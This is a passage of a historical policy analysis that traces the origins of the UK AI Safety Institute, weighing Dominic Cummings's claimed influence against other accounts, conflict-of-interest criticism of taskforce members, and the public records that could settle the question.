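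The government's explanation for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) begins with the release of ChatGPT, which the technology secretary called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the policy paper that introduced the institute (UK government). The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), the director's note from a February 2023 conference, also described progress in AI as having "burst into the consciousness of wider society".

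OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter to call for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May and began to warn about its dangers. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

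The taskforce's purpose changed at about the time of these warnings, so they could explain the change. When ministers launched it in April, they talked about building and using foundation models in Britain as well as making them safe. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of the same three laboratories in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". By the time Hogarth was appointed in June, safety research came first. The other aims remained. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that when the taskforce became AISI, the technology department kept the job of finding public-sector uses for AI.

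On 13 April Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", arguing that a few companies were racing towards a technology they did not understand and that governments should step in. Cummings had recommended Hogarth's account to his readers a month earlier, in a post behind a paywall, but Sunak's advisers could have found Hogarth through his essay, which was widely read.

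Nitarshan Rajkumar was the lone researcher whom Hogarth found in the department. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited him, and according to the taskforce he paused his PhD to join in April 2023. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years when he left in 2024, which would put his start in 2022. Either way, he arrived long after Cummings had left, and the two have no known connection. Clifford said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for Britain's progress in building government expertise on AI, and Hogarth said that he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen.

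Sunak told The Star he created AISI because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Hogarth had used almost the same words to the Lords in September 2023. He explained that private companies had come to lead AI research over the previous decade, so the state could no longer rely on universities for independent expertise. Phillips and his co-authors had made a similar argument in June, but it was already common.

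### 2023 without the people of 2020

Britain would probably still have had a taskforce and a summit if Cummings had never recruited anyone. ChatGPT, the warnings from researchers and a prime minister interested in technology are enough to explain both. The United States, Singapore and Japan later set up safety institutes, so the idea appealed to governments with no connection to Cummings. But they were following Britain's example, and it is harder to say how soon another country would have set one up if Britain had not.

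The form and speed of the British response might well have been different. Without the Vaccine Taskforce, ministers would have lacked a recent, popular precedent for handing an urgent problem to an outsider, and they might have begun with a review or an ordinary departmental unit. That precedent depended on Vallance and Bingham at least as much as on Cummings. Without the Downing Street data team, Hogarth's researchers might have waited longer for computing power. That delay would have mattered because the summit was eight weeks away when they reported in September.

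De Zoete would have been the hardest of the three men to replace, because he led the work from Number 10. Another adviser might have planned a later summit or one less focused on safety. But de Zoete's friendships in politics dated from 2010, and Sunak could have hired him even if Cummings had never worked for Johnson. Clifford had his own connections to the laboratories. Without Phillips, there might have been no proposal for Sentinel, and there would have been one fewer experienced advocate for a powerful taskforce, though the government rejected the boldest parts of his advice.

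Keeping more of what Cummings started might have made a larger difference. Cummings says Johnson sidelined the data team. If Johnson had instead expanded it and hired people who understood frontier models, Hogarth might have found more than one such researcher already in place in June 2023.

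## Other accounts and the records that could test them, 2023–2026

### Replies to Cummings

A limited search found no public reply to Cummings's account from Sunak, Hogarth, Clifford, de Zoete, Phillips, Hassabis or any named official. Sunak's spokesman did respond when news of Sunak's private meetings with Cummings came out, but mainly to deny that Sunak had offered him a job.

These people's silence is weak evidence for or against Cummings's account. He put his fullest version behind a paywall and has never said that his work led to AISI, so they have had little to confirm or deny. De Zoete is now a director of AISI, and serving officials rarely discuss former political advisers in public.

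Phillips has come closest to supporting Cummings's claims. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, he described his team's conversations with worried AI researchers. But he was arguing for regulation rather than responding to Cummings.

### Who gets the credit

In the policy paper that introduced AISI, the UK government called it "an evolution" of the taskforce that the prime minister and technology secretary had announced in April 2023. Cummings does not appear in the paper, but this is only weak evidence against his claims, since ministers seldom thank an earlier prime minister's political advisers. The official account comes closest to his work where the government names the Vaccine Taskforce as its model.

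Sunak gave his own account in a 2026 New York Times interview, which The Star republished. He recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind telling him in Downing Street that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. The reporters traced the institute to that meeting, which took place on 24 May 2023, a month after ministers had announced the taskforce. TIME put the events in the right order and reported that Sunak used the meeting to get the three companies to promise access to their unreleased models. The meeting therefore helps to explain how the taskforce came to test models, but not why ministers created it.

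TIME's account also has a problem with dates. Two people told the magazine that Sunak asked his visitors why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but that statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The three men may have signed it earlier and told Sunak, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. If people close to these events can confuse their order within two years, Cummings's and Phillips's memories of 2020 should also be treated with caution.

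Sunak had another chance to explain where his interest in AI came from in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026). He talked mostly about jobs and said he wished he had told the country more about the changes ahead. He did not mention Cummings or describe how AISI began. He is also an interested witness, since AI is the main part of his legacy and he now advises Anthropic and Microsoft.

Other accounts credit several other people and do not mention Cummings. Clifford wrote on his own website that he had led the design work for the taskforce, though he told the House of Commons science committee that Sunak had seen the need for a summit. UKTN gave similar credit to Rajkumar, and the UK government gave it to de Zoete. These accounts are compatible, because one person can design a unit that another builds.

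Cummings does appear in *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman article based on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous. Dunn starts with the OpenAI T-shirt and the advert for "weirdos and misfits", then turns to the Downing Street data team. Laura Gilbert, who ran the team, had built systems to detect heart disease and to predict how soldiers would behave. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that the team was controversial because it could brief ministers directly, and officials had been used to a "monopoly on advice".

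None of that work concerned the dangers of AI. Dunn's first example of a warning is from 2021, after Cummings had left, when Phillips told a group of MPs that AI models could carry somebody else's politics. This is new evidence that one of the recruits was still concerned about AI, and the MPs who were there could confirm it. But Phillips was talking about political bias, not about people losing control of AI, and he was probably Dunn's source.

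Dunn gives de Zoete a larger part in what followed. De Zoete had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. When he arrived in Number 10, he told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice.

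If this is right, the laboratories' warnings reached Sunak's government through de Zoete, who had his own connection to Altman, and Cummings need not have been involved. The timing is uncertain because Dunn says de Zoete arrived in 2022, while according to his official biography he advised the prime minister on AI from 2023. Cummings met Sunak in December 2022. If de Zoete arrived around then, Cummings could have recommended his old colleague, but there is no evidence that he did.

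Dunn also wrote that Sunak's government had been "almost totally unprepared" for generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Johnson's Number 10 had laid the groundwork.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

In October 2023 The Citizens investigated the taskforce's members, and Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* carried a version of the findings. The campaigners mainly complained that the government was worrying about a distant catastrophe and neglecting harm AI was already doing, such as spreading disinformation. They blamed the influence of large technology companies and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded a lot of research on AI risk.

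The campaigners were worried about Clifford's ties to DeepMind. His company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. A year later Clifford was preparing a summit about the risks of the technology DeepMind makes. The Citizens also cited Clifford's post at ARIA, which it called Cummings's brainchild, and Hassabis's visit to SAGE. The campaigners had similar doubts about Paul Christiano, a researcher on the taskforce who had worked at OpenAI until 2021.

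These questions were fair because a conflict of interest exists when a private interest could affect a public decision, whether or not it does, and outsiders could not check how the government was handling the risk. The taskforce had said its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but the department did not respond. Neither article includes a reply from Clifford, Hassabis or Cummings.

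Hogarth has since told the New York Times that he sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the taskforce, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

The argument about Clifford returned in 2026, when he took a job at Anthropic and planned to go on chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI that this was "a clear conflict of interest" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Clifford resigned from ARIA, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. Tom Darling, a campaigner, criticised the move to Anthropic and wrote that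 Clifford had told him nobody had asked for the resignation (*Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, openDemocracy). Darling also wrote that Cummings had "set up" ARIA, which overstates Cummings's part.

Faculty has attracted criticism of the same kind. Politico reported on its influence, and The New European, citing the Guardian, reported that the company, which Cummings had hired to help Vote Leave, received seven government contracts in 18 months. Lord Agnew, a minister who oversaw the Government Digital Service, owned £90,000 of shares in Faculty. Marc Warner's evidence about an open competition addresses this criticism only for the health service work. It is not clear how friendly Warner and Cummings were. An unnamed source told the New Statesman, "I don't know how close they really are."

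These critics had no wish to flatter Cummings, but they don't independently confirm his account, because they were not in Number 10 and relied on him for his part in the story. The links that The Citizens supplied include a Sky News account of his evidence to MPs and a post from his own X account.

The critics' accusation would hold up even if Cummings had never influenced AI policy, because Clifford's investors would still have included the founders of DeepMind. The critics also attributed the government's interest in catastrophe to technology companies and effective altruists, who they said had persuaded Sunak. If they were right, Cummings's Number 10 accounts for less of that interest.

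### What the records could settle

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street's data revolution?* (2020) complained of "surprisingly little public information" about Number 10's plans for data. Much of what has come out since comes from investigations into Covid.

The SAGE minutes support the claim that Number 10 had real contact with DeepMind, but they are unlikely to help test the other three claims.

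Evidence to Parliament and the Covid inquiry is more useful on contacts, because witnesses described who had spoken to whom. The inquiry took evidence on oath, which select committees rarely do, and it could compel people to hand over documents. But its files could contain an email about AI risk that was never published because it was irrelevant to the pandemic. A parliamentary committee could ask witnesses about AI directly. Phillips could say when he spoke to the AI researchers and whom he told, which would help to show whether Number 10 took the subject seriously in 2020 and whether its recruits stayed concerned after Cummings left. Sunak and de Zoete could say whose advice led to the taskforce. They would be relying on memory, and they have reputations to protect, so MPs would need to ask for documents as well.

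Departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with the date and a few words on the purpose. These could show whether Johnson met any AI laboratories in 2019 or 2020, and whether Altman saw Sunak in early 2023, as Dunn reported. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs told Sunak in the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had met Anthropic once as prime minister, at the May 2023 roundtable, though he might have come across the company at larger events.

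The lists of meetings are much less useful for checking Cummings's own contacts. When he was a special adviser, the government published special advisers' meetings with senior media figures but not those with companies or researchers. The lists would therefore omit any meetings he had with Hassabis, so the absence of such meetings is not evidence against his claim of real contact. The lists also leave out private and party political meetings, such as Cummings's talks with Sunak.

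Lists of official roles have gaps too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) gives 1 August 2023 as the start of his first post there, but according to TIME he was helping to design the taskforce that spring. The list therefore omits the part of his work most relevant to the taskforce's origins.

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for documents, and it normally has 20 working days to reply. A good request would be narrow, such as one for any advice to the prime minister on the risks of advanced AI between January and November 2020. Such advice would be strong evidence that Number 10 took the subject seriously. A request for the advice Sunak received in early 2023 could test whether any of the earlier work helped cause the taskforce.

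Officials can often withhold these papers. The Act has exemptions for policy advice and frank discussion, which officials must weigh against the public interest, and an absolute exemption for material from the intelligence agencies. A government department can also refuse a request if the search would cost more than £600, or about 24 hours of work. Requests about spending tend to succeed more often. Darling's group used such requests to find that more than a third of the government's "Sovereign AI" funding had gone to companies with American owners. If the Cabinet Office replied that it held nothing on AI risk from 2020, that would be evidence against the existence of an organised programme.

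Private messages could help test all four claims. A 2020 text from Cummings to Hassabis about the dangers of AI would be evidence that the two were in contact and that Cummings was worried. Messages among his recruits in 2021 could show whether they kept pressing the subject. A message to Sunak or de Zoete in early 2023 that proposed a taskforce or recommended Hogarth would be the best evidence yet that Cummings influenced the outcome. The Freedom of Information Act covers messages about official business on personal phones, but they can be released only if someone has kept them. Sunak told the Covid inquiry that he no longer had his messages from the pandemic because he had changed phones several times. People tend to publish messages that make them look good, so a complete conversation would be better evidence than a screenshot.

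Departments must normally send the official papers they select for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, so those from 2019 are due by 2039 and those from 2020 by 2040. They can hold sensitive papers back for longer, and they destroy many that they do not select. The 20 years run from the latest paper in a file, so officials who opened a file on AI in 2020 and closed it in 2023 could keep it until 2043. Papers from 2019 and 2020 could show whether Number 10 took advanced AI seriously and which researchers it dealt with, and those from 2021 and 2022 could show whether Phillips and the data team carried the concern forward. Ministers created the taskforce in 2023, so the papers most likely to show what caused it are not due until 2043.
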